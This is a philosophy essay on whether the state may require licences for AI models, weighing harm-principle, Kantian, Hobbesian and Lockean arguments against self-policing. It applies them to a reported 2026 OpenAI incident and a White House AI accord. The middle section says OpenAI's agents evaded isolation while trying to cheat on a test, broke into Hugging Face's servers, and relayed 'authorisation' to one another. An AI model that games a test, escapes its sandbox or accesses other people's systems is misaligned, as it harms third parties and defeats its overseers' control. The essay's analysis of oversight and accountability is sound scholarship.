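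A licensing rule can be worthwhile even if most of the models it covers are safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 developers each sincerely believe their model is safe, and five of them are wrong. Each of the five dangerous models would cause $2 billion in expected harm, and each review costs $50 million. Reviewing all 100 models costs $5 billion, including $4.75 billion spent on safe ones. If the reviews stop three of the five dangerous models, they prevent $6 billion in expected harm, which is more than they cost. An exemption for developers who believe their models are safe would save the $5 billion but prevent none of the harm, since all 100 would claim it.

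Deterrence is a reason to fine every company that skips review, even if its model turns out to be safe. Suppose a developer would save $50 million by skipping review and thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is dangerous. If the state reliably fines every unlicensed release $100 million, the developer does better to apply. If the state fines only dangerous releases, the developer expects to pay $5 million, which is less than it saves by skipping review. To deter it, the state would have to raise the fine above $1 billion. The fine would have to exceed $10 billion for a developer that put the danger at 0.5%, so the most overconfident developers, who most need checking, would be the hardest to deter.

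Only some harm principles permit this reasoning. Edwards distinguishes act-centred principles from instrumental ones. Under an act-centred principle, the state may criminalise an act only if the act itself is harmful or, in some versions, creates an unjustified risk of harm. That would rule out punishing the harmless release. Under an instrumental principle, the state may criminalise a type of act only if doing so would probably prevent harm. A ban on all unlicensed releases could meet that condition, because it would probably prevent some harmful ones.

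The instrumental test alone is far too easy to pass. Edwards points out that a ban on picking daisies would probably prevent a few back injuries and allergic reactions. So he adds two conditions: there must be no morally better way to prevent the harm, and the ban must not do harm out of proportion to the harm it prevents. A licensing law could fail the first condition if incident reports and outside audits would prevent nearly as much harm.

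### Fining this developer

These reasons support having the rule and threatening everyone with the fine. They less clearly support carrying out the threat against a company whose release was harmless. The fine can't make that release safer, so its main benefit is its effect on later decisions by this company and others. Suppose only one official knows about the release, the company is about to close, and nobody would find out if she let the matter drop. Then the fine would deter nobody. One could reply that officials who make exceptions will sometimes misjudge them, so she should always impose the fine. That gives her a good reason to distrust her own judgement, but in this example her judgement is correct. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart called it "rule worship" to follow a generally useful rule when breaking it would do more good.

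There is also a moral objection to fining one company to deter others. Edwards quotes the criminal lawyers Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner, who argue that the state treats a person merely as a means if it censures and punishes her to prevent harm that might occur if her conduct were lawful. Ripstein similarly thinks that the liberal idea of individual responsibility rules out prohibiting conduct that interferes with nobody just because the prohibition makes some other, genuine crime less likely.

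Edwards replies that using people as a means is objectionable only if one treats them as nothing more than that. In an example he borrows from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, a traveller uses a ticket-seller to get a ticket, but does nothing wrong as long as he also respects the ticket-seller as someone with projects of his own. Lawmakers can show similar respect by criminalising only conduct that is morally wrong and deserves punishment. The objection therefore depends on whether the harmless release was morally wrong, and Edwards gives a reason to think it could have been. If a general ban prevents harm and places little burden on harmless people, it may be morally justified. Breaking it is then wrong, even for someone whose own act creates no risk.

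This is probably the best instrumental answer, but it depends on the burden of compliance being small. Obeying a speed limit delays an expert driver by a few minutes, whereas a $50 million review and a delay of several months could bankrupt a small company. It also seems odd that the company's wrong is breaking a rule that exists because of other companies' mistakes. Unfairness may explain the wrong better. A competitor that applied for a licence lost six months of sales while it waited, and the company that released its model without one took some of its customers. A fine much smaller than $100 million might be enough to remove that advantage.

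Edwards separates why doing a certain kind of thing should make people liable to punishment from when, and how severely, the state should punish them. His harm principle addresses only the first question. He is also writing about criminal law, where a conviction publicly condemns the offender. Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, whose work he draws on, argue that convicting someone who has done nothing morally wrong is a kind of public defamation. That worry is weaker for civil penalties, such as those in California's SB 53, though the company would still want to know why it owed the money.

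### A nap in someone else's bed

Ripstein thinks that some harmless acts are wrong for reasons unrelated to the effects of having a rule. His best-known example is from *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006). In Edwards's retelling, someone enters another person's home without permission, naps in the bed and leaves. The owner never finds out, and the nap has no discernible effects. Most people would agree that the napper wronged the owner, and Ripstein thinks that any plausible liberalism would let the state punish him. But the nap did no harm on any plausible conception of harm. A defender of the harm principle could count the violation of the owner's rights as a harm. Antony Duff, another philosopher of criminal law, objects that the principle becomes vacuous if one adjusts the definition of harm whenever an act seems fit for punishment.

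Ripstein replaces the harm principle with a "sovereignty principle", named after Mill's remark in *On Liberty* that the individual is sovereign over his own body and mind. It holds that everyone is entitled to decide how to use their own body and property, consistent with the same entitlement for everyone else. The napper wronged the owner by using the bed for his own purposes without permission. The owner doesn't need to show any loss, because it was up to him who slept there. On this view, the state may use coercion only to protect each person's equal independence.

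Edwards thinks the example doesn't refute an instrumental harm principle. He compares two worlds that differ only in whether harmless trespass is a crime. Where it is legal, more people would trespass, and some would do harm by accident, for example by entering a house whose occupant they wrongly thought was on holiday. Some householders would spend money on security, while others who couldn't afford it would feel less able to enjoy their homes. So criminalising even harmless trespass would probably prevent some harm.

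Ripstein and Duff both object that this is the wrong kind of reason for punishing the napper. Hamish Stewart makes the same objection about rape. If the state may criminalise it only because permitting it would harm others, he argues, the law fails to take the victim seriously. Edwards answers that his principle does not explain why trespass or rape is wrong. It forbids the state to criminalise even a serious wrong unless doing so would probably prevent harm. That answer seems right, but anyone who accepts it needs another explanation of the napper's wrong. Edwards and Ripstein would still disagree about cases where enforcement prevents no harm. Edwards imagines people who trespass at night with no risk that the owner will detect them, and he doubts that others may stop them by means likely to harm the trespassers.

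Tadros (2011), in *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition*, argues that harm and sovereignty each capture only part of the truth. Suppose someone wants to give up her own interests for the sake of a stranger, and another person forcibly prevents her. The interference may leave her better off, so a harm principle has trouble explaining why the state may punish it. Sovereignty explains this easily, but on its own it protects people from harm only when someone has interfered with their sovereignty. Tadros finds this particularly unattractive for people who lack the capacity to govern their own lives. Ripstein holds that touching an unconscious person co-opts her powers, which Tadros considers odd to say of someone in a coma, who has no power to do anything. *Sovereignty and Consent* (2023), a chapter of Steven Wall's book *Enforcing Morality*, also concludes that the two principles complement each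 other and that neither has priority, although some critics think that sovereignty makes appeals to harm redundant.

Ripstein's view also has to rule out punishing people for private immorality. The political theorist Colin Bird replied to him in *Harm versus sovereignty*, and Ripstein responded with *Legal moralism and the harm principle* (2007). Legal moralism is the view that the state may punish conduct just because it is immoral. If the state may punish a harmless nap, it isn't obvious why it should have to tolerate harmless blasphemy. The sovereignty principle suggests a fairly clear reason, since someone who blasphemes alone at home uses nobody else's body or property. But the same seems to be true of the company that released the harmless model, which is a problem for supporters of licensing.

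### Hindering a hindrance

Ripstein's principle develops Kant's account of when coercion is rightful. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant describes rightful coercion as "a hindering of a hindrance to freedom". By freedom he means independence from being constrained by another person's choice, as far as everyone can have that independence under the same law. A kidnapper who locks someone in a cellar hinders that person's freedom. A police officer who breaks down the door and restrains him also uses force, but unlike his, her force is consistent with equal freedom for everyone, because it only removes an obstacle that he had no right to create. Kant concludes that a right already includes permission to use force against those who violate it, so no one has to show separately that the force will have good results.

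It is harder to see how a fine hinders anything. *Legal Coercion as a Moral Problem?*, a chapter in Brecher and Hirsch's *Sanctions and Coercion* (2025), distinguishes physical coercion, which restricts what someone does, from psychological coercion, which works through fear of consequences such as punishment. The chapter takes Kant's formula to be about physical coercion. An order to switch off the servers could hinder a wrongful release while it is still going on, but a fine paid a year later can't. Ripstein tries to solve this problem in *Force and Freedom* (2009). He reads Kant as holding that an offender exempts himself from public law, and that punishment upholds the law by denying the exemption any effect. This account fits the unlicensed developer quite well, but it assumes that the state had the right to require a licence.

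The chapter also argues that the right to coerce does not follow from independence alone. Some scholars treat Kant's legal philosophy as separate from his moral philosophy, so that equal independence needs no moral foundation. According to the chapter, they cannot explain why anyone has an unconditional duty to respect other people's independence, and have to appeal to prudence instead. But a developer that felt strong enough to ignore the law might have no prudential reason to obey it.

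Its own account starts from the observation that using force on a person needs a justification, unlike using force on a stone, because people are autonomous and therefore ends in themselves. But each person's protection from force has to be compatible with everyone else's, so someone who violates another's rights has, to that extent, no claim against being stopped. If this is correct, the Kantian argument needs a moral foundation that independence doesn't supply. But the result in the licensing case would be much the same, because the people who own and run the company could still object to the fine if the release violated nobody's rights.

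### Whose freedom the release hindered

The developer trained the model on its own computers, with data it had permission to use, and its customers chose to use the product. Even without a licensing law, it would have wronged someone if it had stolen a rival's weights or if the model had broken into other people's systems. Competitors lost customers, but they had no right to keep them. If I open a better café across the street from yours, I make the world less favourable to your plans, but on Ripstein's reading of Kant that alone doesn't interfere with your independence. So it seems that the release hindered nobody's freedom and that the fine restricts the company's. Accepting both the harm principle and the sovereignty principle doesn't help to justify the fine, because the release, considered by itself, breaches neither.

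Tadros mentions a case that supports the opposite conclusion. Someone who has complete control over a dangerous weapon can't be called negligent about its use, but Tadros doubts, as most people would, that the state would therefore have to let people possess nuclear weapons. One explanation is that nobody's control is ever that complete, so private possession always puts others at risk. Another is that no private person should hold that much power over others, however careful they are. The second explanation could apply to a very capable model that its developer controlled perfectly, but it doesn't obviously apply to the model in the example, which can't do anything terrible.

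### Prohibitions as general injunctions

Ripstein's *Prohibition and Preemption* (1999) offers another explanation of how a harmless act can be punishable, which is that some criminal prohibitions are something like general injunctions. An injunction is a court order to do or not do something, and courts often issue one to prevent a wrong. If a factory plans to pour waste into a river, a neighbour downstream can ask a court to forbid it. If the factory disobeys the order, the court can punish it for contempt even if the waste turns out to be harmless. The court issued the order to protect the neighbour's rights, but the factory's offence is disobeying the order. If a licensing law works the same way, an unlicensed release can be an offence even if the model is safe.

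The comparison fits licensing well in that only the inventor of the example knows for certain that the model is safe. Before review, the regulator can't distinguish it from a model that would help someone make a virus, and spreading a virus hinders people's freedom directly, by injuring or killing them. A ban on releasing any unreviewed model could therefore protect people's independence as well as reduce expected harm. The developer's offence would be relying on its own judgement of the model where the law requires an official's.

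But a court normally issues an injunction against a particular party, on evidence that this party threatens someone's rights. A court that knew the facts of the example would have no reason to stop the release. The licensing law binds this developer anyway, largely because other models are dangerous. That comes close to prohibiting an act that interferes with nobody in order to make other crimes less likely, which Ripstein himself objects to.

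He could reply that the law stops each developer from acting on an unverified belief about its own model, and doesn't use anyone to deter others. This reply works only if private judgement on such matters is itself incompatible with other people's independence. Kant argues for something like that in his case for public institutions, but the comparison with injunctions doesn't support it. The comparison explains why harmlessness is no defence to breaking a valid order, but not why the licensing requirement is valid.

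Two American cases about marching without a permit show why validity matters. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld the contempt convictions of Martin Luther King Jr. and other ministers who had defied an injunction against marching. It refused to consider whether the injunction was unconstitutional, because they had not challenged it in court before they marched. Two years later, in *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham*, the Court reversed a separate conviction of one of those ministers, Fred Shuttlesworth, for breaking the city's permit law during the same campaign. It held that people may ignore an unconstitutional licensing law of that kind and challenge it afterwards. Those cases concerned free expression, and courts might give a software company less leeway. But if a licensing law for AI had the full force of an injunction, a developer that released a safe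 model without permission could not argue in its defence that the state had no right to require the licence.

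## The Hugging Face intrusion and developers as judges of their own conduct

A developer that ignores a licensing law relies on its own judgement of its model. The example of the harmless release left unclear why this wrongs anyone if the judgement is right. Kant's answer comes from a more general argument about why people need public institutions. In July 2026 OpenAI's software broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI then investigated itself and decided when its work could continue. The episode shows what Kant's argument can and cannot explain about AI developers.

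### Who knew, and when

OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, could exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. They got round both restrictions while trying to cheat on the test. Over several days, without any person telling them to, they broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

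In late May, an OpenAI team noticed some agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, the company opened a security incident, but the leaders in charge did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. The tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI began investigating only on 19 July, after an alert, and connected the attack with its own agents the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face did.

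Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company largely agrees, though it says it is judging with hindsight.

Other victims waited much longer to hear. A portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed in June, but the Australian government learned of it only in September. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

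### Who investigated, and who decided to stop

OpenAI ran the main investigation of the Hugging Face attack itself, with advice from outside firms. At its invitation, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also spent six days on its premises. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly everything it reviewed dated from 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists what the agreement left out, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

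OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the researchers' report. METR took no payment and describes the company as very forthcoming, since OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and gave them more data when they asked. But METR admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. It says this worry affected some judgement calls in drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

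OpenAI also decided for itself to stop work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response to the attack and to the growing abilities of Astra, its next model. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Some of this work soon resumed under new controls. Earlier that month, OpenAI had delayed Astra's release, and a White House official told reporters that the company had informed the administration "voluntarily", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

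A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that training resumed on 1 October. The company did not announce this until 23 October. On 22 October, METR and Redwood had described further weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

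OpenAI says it will slow or stop "whenever we find that proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk". So OpenAI decides what counts as unacceptable, whether the facts meet that standard, and what to do about it. None of this shows bad faith, and the pauses cost the company money and delayed its research. But if Kant is right, good faith isn't enough to justify this arrangement.

### One company's choice

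In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, the sixth chapter of *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein reconstructs Kant's argument. States collect taxes, lock people up and impose binding decisions on private disputes, yet the ordinary, fallible people who run them could not rightfully do any of these things alone. To explain how states can rightfully do these things, Kant imagines a state of nature, in which people have private rights but no public law. He found three defects in this condition that would remain "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be", whereas Hobbes and Locke blamed its problems on human failings such as bias and ignorance.

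One of them concerns how anyone can place other people under a new obligation. Suppose you fence off a field that nobody owns. Yesterday I could walk across it, and today I must keep out, even while you are away. Leaving me plenty of other land makes that obligation easier to bear, but doesn't explain why your decision binds me. Kant's answer is that your decision to claim the field can bind me only if you make it using a power that everyone, including me, has conferred on you through public institutions. He calls the choice of a single private party a unilateral will, and a choice made through public institutions in the name of everyone an omnilateral will.

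A legislature confers such powers and also fills in the details. Without a legislature, we can work out that owning land must involve taking control of it, but not whether that means putting up a fence, farming the land or signing a register. Someone has to choose one rule for everyone.

The same is true of keeping AI agents under control. Nearly everyone agrees that a developer should keep its agents out of other people's computers, but that leaves open how much isolation and monitoring it owes those people. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. It can impose this rule on its staff, but it can't settle by itself what it owes Hugging Face. Hugging Face couldn't impose a stricter rule on OpenAI either. On Kant's view, neither company could impose its rule on the other even by showing that the rule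 was best for both, because private parties can't force others into an arrangement just for those others' benefit.

During the attack, one agent held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted the word "GO", and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. But the second agent had no more right to be there than the first, so it could not authorise the first to continue.

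The philosopher A. John Simmons objects that people acting alone impose obligations on others all the time. If I start practising my serve on a public tennis court, you have to keep off it. If I register an invention, you may not copy it. I can also buy the rare stamp you were saving for, or lead a party of noisy children along the path where you go for solitude. Ripstein answers that the tennis court and patent examples already depend on public rules, so they support Kant. Buying the stamp or leading the walk disappoints other people but gives them no new obligation, since in the case of the stamp, you already had to leave it alone when someone else owned it.

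Releasing a powerful AI model seems more like buying the stamp. It may force a bank to spend more on security, as a crime wave would, but it doesn't place the bank under a duty. The problem of unilateral choice therefore doesn't show that a company usurps public power whenever it changes the world without asking. The complaint that nobody authorised AI companies to transform society needs a different argument, perhaps one about domination.

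### Assurance among the well-meaning

Even when everyone knows who owns what, Kant thinks that I have no enforceable duty to leave your belongings alone unless I have assurance that you and everyone else will leave mine alone. If I hold back while you remain free to take my things, I make my property available for your purposes. Ripstein imagines a person with guard dogs and weapons living beside someone with neither. Even if the armed neighbour is kind and takes nothing, the weaker one keeps her things only because of his kindness, and he has no obligation to go on being kind.

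She needs an executive, a public body strong enough to enforce everyone's rights. Ripstein thinks an executive gives assurance mainly through remedies. If you take my pen, it is still mine, and officials can make you return it or pay for a new one. Since you can't expect to gain by taking it, you also have less reason to try. He treats this deterrent effect as secondary. The remedy matters even when deterrence is useless, as when a miner follows a seam of coal under a neighbour's land without realising it.

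That case is quite close to OpenAI's, since nobody at OpenAI intended the intrusion. The company has since improved its procedures. It now expects staff on duty to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. Even if this rule is excellent, OpenAI can drop it next year, and outsiders who relied on it would have no ground for complaint unless the law gave them one.

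In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes pacing as giving oneself enough time to reach reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or under compulsion. Axios cautions that there is "no assurance" that OpenAI or Anthropic will do so. That warning is about how the companies might behave under pressure, but Kant's point would hold even if both always took enough time, because other people's security would still depend on the companies' choices.

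Kant held a different view earlier, telling students in his 1784 lectures on natural law that people would not need a civil state if they all had the same insight into what is right and the same good will. Ripstein regards the later view as Kant's considered one. Many readers will probably find the earlier view more natural, and it would change the case for regulating AI. A developer with a long enough record of good conduct might use it to argue that it no longer needed supervision, an argument the later view does not support.

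### Hobbes and the fear of falling behind

People in the AI industry also worry about being careful when nobody else is, but for a different reason. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026. On 12 September Amodei, its chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic promised to do the first of these by itself, but it couldn't do the other two alone.

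This is close to a problem Hobbes described, in which nobody wants to be the first to keep an agreement in case the other side takes advantage. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to wait six months before training a new model. The figures are invented profits in billions of dollars.

| | The other waits | The other goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 8 | 2 |
| You go ahead | 10 | 5 |

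Each developer makes more by going ahead, whatever the other does. So both go ahead and make $5 billion each, although they would have made $8 billion each if both had waited. A reliable fine of more than $3 billion for going ahead would solve this by making waiting more profitable, whatever the other developer does.

If the managers of both companies would keep a promise to wait even at a loss, the fine becomes unnecessary and the Hobbesian problem disappears, but the Kantian problem remains. Ripstein compares such voluntary arrangements to alliances between states, which any member may leave when its aims change. Companies would likewise be free to leave a pacing agreement that had no public enforcement, even if they had signed it sincerely.

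Hobbes gives a better argument than Kant for compulsory pacing, and his argument is instrumental. Kantian assurance protects what belongs to people, and Anthropic has no right to the customers it might lose to OpenAI by waiting. The rights at stake belong to outsiders such as Hugging Face. Protecting those rights requires each laboratory to keep its agents out of outsiders' systems, which the laboratories can do without coordinating their pace.

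### A dispute that neither side can settle

The remaining defect Kant identifies is that someone has to judge how a rule applies to a particular case. A contract may require delivery within a reasonable time, and two honest people may disagree about whether nine days was reasonable. Someone would also have to apply any further rule defining "reasonable". Ripstein points out that what counts as reasonable can't simply be up to either party. If I owed you only my best efforts, for example, your safety would depend on how competent I happened to be.

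OpenAI's agents clearly should not have been on Hugging Face's servers, but it is harder to judge whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care. OpenAI could say that it had tested the isolated environment beforehand and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. Hugging Face could reply that an OpenAI team had seen unauthorised internet access weeks earlier, and that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring system on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

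On Kant's account, neither company has to accept the other's verdict, and a company that gave in just to avoid trouble would be failing to assert its rights. A court's verdict, however, binds them both. Ripstein stresses that the highest court has the last word because it has public authority to decide for everyone, and that it has this authority even though it can make mistakes.

METR couldn't have played this role even if OpenAI had given it access to every file and the researchers had not worried about being invited back. Its findings are evidence that a court might find very persuasive, but they impose no duty on anyone. Critics fairly complain that the inquiry's scope was narrow, but a wider scope would only have produced better evidence.

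Kant also wanted different bodies to make the law, enforce it and judge disputes. Ripstein's reason is that if whoever decides a case can change the rule to suit it, the parties are subject to that person's choice rather than to law. This reason has little to do with corruption. Companies routinely combine these functions, which is fine when they are managing their own affairs. The objection applies when the same staff write the rule, apply it and carry out the decision, and the result is supposed to settle what the company owes to others.

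### Servers and lives

The examples so far have concerned property because Ripstein limits the assurance argument to acquired rights, such as those under contracts or to things one owns. The argument doesn't cover your right to your own body, which you have without doing anything to acquire it. Your body, unlike your possessions, is also never apart from you. You may push away an attacker without first securing a promise that others will leave you alone, because pushing him away takes nothing that is his.

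This is awkward for AI because the argument for public enforcement is most direct when an agent copies data from a server without physically touching anyone. It seems less direct when a model might help someone kill thousands of people, the danger that most of the proposed laws address.

Ripstein does extend public authority to the protection of life, but less directly. He notes that even self-defence can lead to disputes with no answer, such as whether I have attacked you if I shout and startle you at the edge of a cliff. In a state of nature each person may act on what seems right to them, so two people could fight, each honestly believing that he was defending himself against the other. A state can't consistently enforce property rights while leaving everyone free to decide when to use force to defend themselves, so it must set common standards for self-defence too.

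A man might sincerely believe that a company's next model will kill his family, and set out to destroy the company's data centre. Guards who sincerely believe the model is safe might stop him by force. Both sides would say they are preventing aggression. Unless some public body can decide whether the model is dangerous, we have only his judgement against the company's. This is a good reason to have such a body, and it doesn't depend on any claim about property.

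But a court that decides afterwards is not much use here. Ripstein says that later verdicts make people's rights of self-defence consistent "at the level of repair". Repair is enough for a stolen pen, but when people die it has the same weakness as liability. If public law is meant to make rights effective, there is a strong case for letting an official judge some dangers before anyone acts on them. Ripstein's chapter doesn't draw this conclusion, and the argument would still need an account of how likely the harm must be, since almost anything might kill someone.

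### Courts and police, or permission in advance

The United States already has legislatures, police and courts, and Hugging Face can sue, so OpenAI does not operate in a state of nature. A sceptic could therefore accept Kant's whole account of public authority and still deny that it supports any new rule for AI developers.

Such a sceptic might also think that ordinary law already remedies all three defects. Legislatures and courts have long defined unauthorised access and negligence, officials enforce judgements, and judges settle disputes about what care was reasonable. Kant's argument would then count against only a developer that claimed to be above the law, which OpenAI has not done.

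The Medicare case suggests one reply. Ripstein notes that the state leaves it to the owner of a private right to decide whether to bring a claim. But a government can't bring a claim, or send the police, over an intrusion it hasn't heard about. If people's assurance depends on remedies, they need some way to learn that they have a claim. This supports a legal duty to tell victims promptly. Since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, it may also support a duty to monitor its agents and keep records. Both duties apply before any dispute reaches a court, though neither requires developers to get permission to train or release a model.

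Whether the state may go further depends on what it may use its powers for. Ripstein holds that Kant's solution covers laws in pursuit of public purposes as well as laws about private disputes. In chapters 7 and 8 of *Force and Freedom*, he argues that officials may act only for such purposes, and one of his examples is providing roads. If private owners held all the land around your house, you could visit a friend only with their permission, even if they always gave it. Public roads remove that dependence, and Ripstein's argument for them doesn't rely on any benefit to trade.

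A licence for dangerous models could serve a public purpose in this sense if it protected people from attack, or protected the institutions that uphold everyone's rights. Software that can break into a government portal is an obvious candidate for such a licence. It would be harder to defend a licence meant to protect existing firms from competition, or perhaps even one meant to make the country richer. Ripstein also limits the means a state may use. It may close some land to private ownership, say for a nature reserve, but it may not ban private ownership altogether. A rule requiring approval before release easily passes that test, since the developer keeps its computers and may use them for other things.

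So the argument permits licensing without requiring it. Capps and Rivers (2024), in *The Postulate of Public Right*, reach a similar view of Kant's constitution as a whole. On their reading, people have a duty to one another to enter a public legal order, and may force each other to do so, but apart from rare cases of egregious injustice, the constraints on what the legislature then enacts are largely procedural. Kant might not object if one country passed something like the MONITOR Act and another relied on lawsuits and incident reports. Legislators choosing between these approaches would have to compare costs and risks, much as instrumentalists recommend.

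### Consent and the Lockean reply

Followers of Locke think Kant has made things too complicated. On their view, Hugging Face owned its servers whether or not any public body had authorised it to, and that ownership is enough to make the intrusion by OpenAI's agents a wrong against it. People in a state of nature can have full property rights and enforce them. They may well want a government, because they judge their own cases badly and are often too weak to collect what others owe them, but a government gets its right to rule from the consent of the governed.

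Simmons develops this into a challenge to almost every existing state. Ripstein's *Authority and Coercion* explains that Simmons separates two claims that defenders of the state tend to conflate: that a state's demands are morally defensible, and that this state has a right to force you to comply. A licensing agency might be wise, fair and good at preventing disasters, and a developer could still ask when it had agreed to obey. Most people have never clearly consented to their government, and Simmons would say that this counts against the government's right to coerce them.

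The Lockean account fits the break-in well, because it seems odd to say that Hugging Face had only a provisional claim to its own data until a legislature acted. Kant's account does better with the question of reasonable care, since there may be no fact about exactly how much monitoring one company owes another until somebody sets a standard. If so, consent can't be the only justification for regulation. A developer that refused to consent to any common standard would in effect be claiming to set its own, and the others affected never consented to that either.

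Kant's account has its own problem with consent, however. An omnilateral will is supposed to be everyone's, but a few hundred legislators vote, and many of the people they bind wanted something else. Elijah (2025), in *Kantian-Republicanism*, argues that Kant treats the state as our agent, so that its decisions count as ours, and that he has to postulate a special, non-empirical kind of consent to explain how it became our agent. Elijah also rejects Ripstein's division of the argument into three defects. He finds Kant's postulated consent unacceptable and would replace it with actual popular control over the government. If he is right about popular control, an AI regulator's authority would depend partly on whether the public could really influence it. A statute passed by an elected Congress would help, but it might not be enough if the agency then acted however it chose.

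### If bias matters only because of its results

An instrumentalist has a simpler objection to OpenAI's position. Companies judge their own cases badly because they have money and reputations at stake, and bad judgements get people hurt. The evidence from July fits this view. OpenAI had strong safeguards for its public products but did not extend all of them to its internal tests, where customers would never have noticed the difference. Outsiders who looked at its systems found weaknesses it had missed. If a public agency would judge better than the company, which is the condition Raz's account of authority sets, that is reason enough to give the agency the power to decide.

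The two views disagree about a company that judges well. For ten years, a developer might pause and resume training on exactly the days that the best possible regulator would have chosen, tell victims within hours, and pay them in full. An instrumentalist could object only that this might not last, or that nobody could have known in advance that it would. Kant would still object, because the victims depend on the developer's goodwill.

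Kant's view is convincing about compensation. Someone whose property you have damaged should be able to demand payment, and having to depend on your generosity would be insulting. Enforceable claims are also useful, as an instrumentalist can point out, because people who have them can plan and borrow with confidence, but that doesn't seem to be why the victim would feel insulted. Kant's view is less convincing about the timing of a pause. No particular person had a right to have OpenAI stop training for 11 days, or for 20, and if the pause was long enough to make everyone safe, it is hard to see who has a complaint.

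The opposite case is harder for Kant's view. Suppose a lawful agency is slow and badly run, and it blocks a security tool that the developer correctly believes would prevent attacks on hospitals. If authority doesn't depend on getting the answer right, the developer must obey, and patients may die as a result. A Kantian can say that the developer should challenge the decision in court and campaign for a better statute. Most people would accept that if the mistake delayed the tool by a few weeks, but they would find it much harder to accept if the agency's mistakes kept causing thousands of deaths. Kant's three defects provide no threshold at which the agency would lose its claim to decide.

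## The White House Accord, private auditors and self-policing

Letting AI companies police themselves is one alternative to a public agency that might be slow and make serious mistakes. The Trump administration broadly took this approach in autumn 2026. Kant would have objected even if the companies behaved perfectly, because of the three defects he found in life without public law. Republican philosophers, who think of freedom as having no master, reach a similar conclusion with a simpler argument.

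### What the companies agreed to

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities and unintended behaviour, and to make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator would each check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent directors would receive all the reports and see that the company fixed any problems.

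The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump said that AI firms should police themselves. He also called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Unlike a constitution, the accord cannot be enforced in court and does not bind those who never signed it, such as Microsoft, whose chief executive attended the White House meeting. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as accepting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

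Each company can choose its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord provides for no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says that Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities.

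On 3 December, administration officials met the companies to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House's statement that the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. A company that misses these dates will not break any law. If it falsely told customers that an auditor had approved its models, a consumer-protection agency might accuse it of deception, but the missing audit would not itself be an offence.

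### If self-policing worked just as well

Two hypothetical countries have the same AI companies and the same models. In one, a statute requires outside audits and the state fines companies that skip them. In the other, the companies have signed something like the accord. AI causes three deaths a year in each country, the audits cost the same, and everyone knows that these figures will never change. That last assumption is unrealistic, since companies under pressure from rivals do break their promises, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. But preferring the statute because promises are fragile is an instrumental reason, and the example excludes it to test whether any other reason remains.

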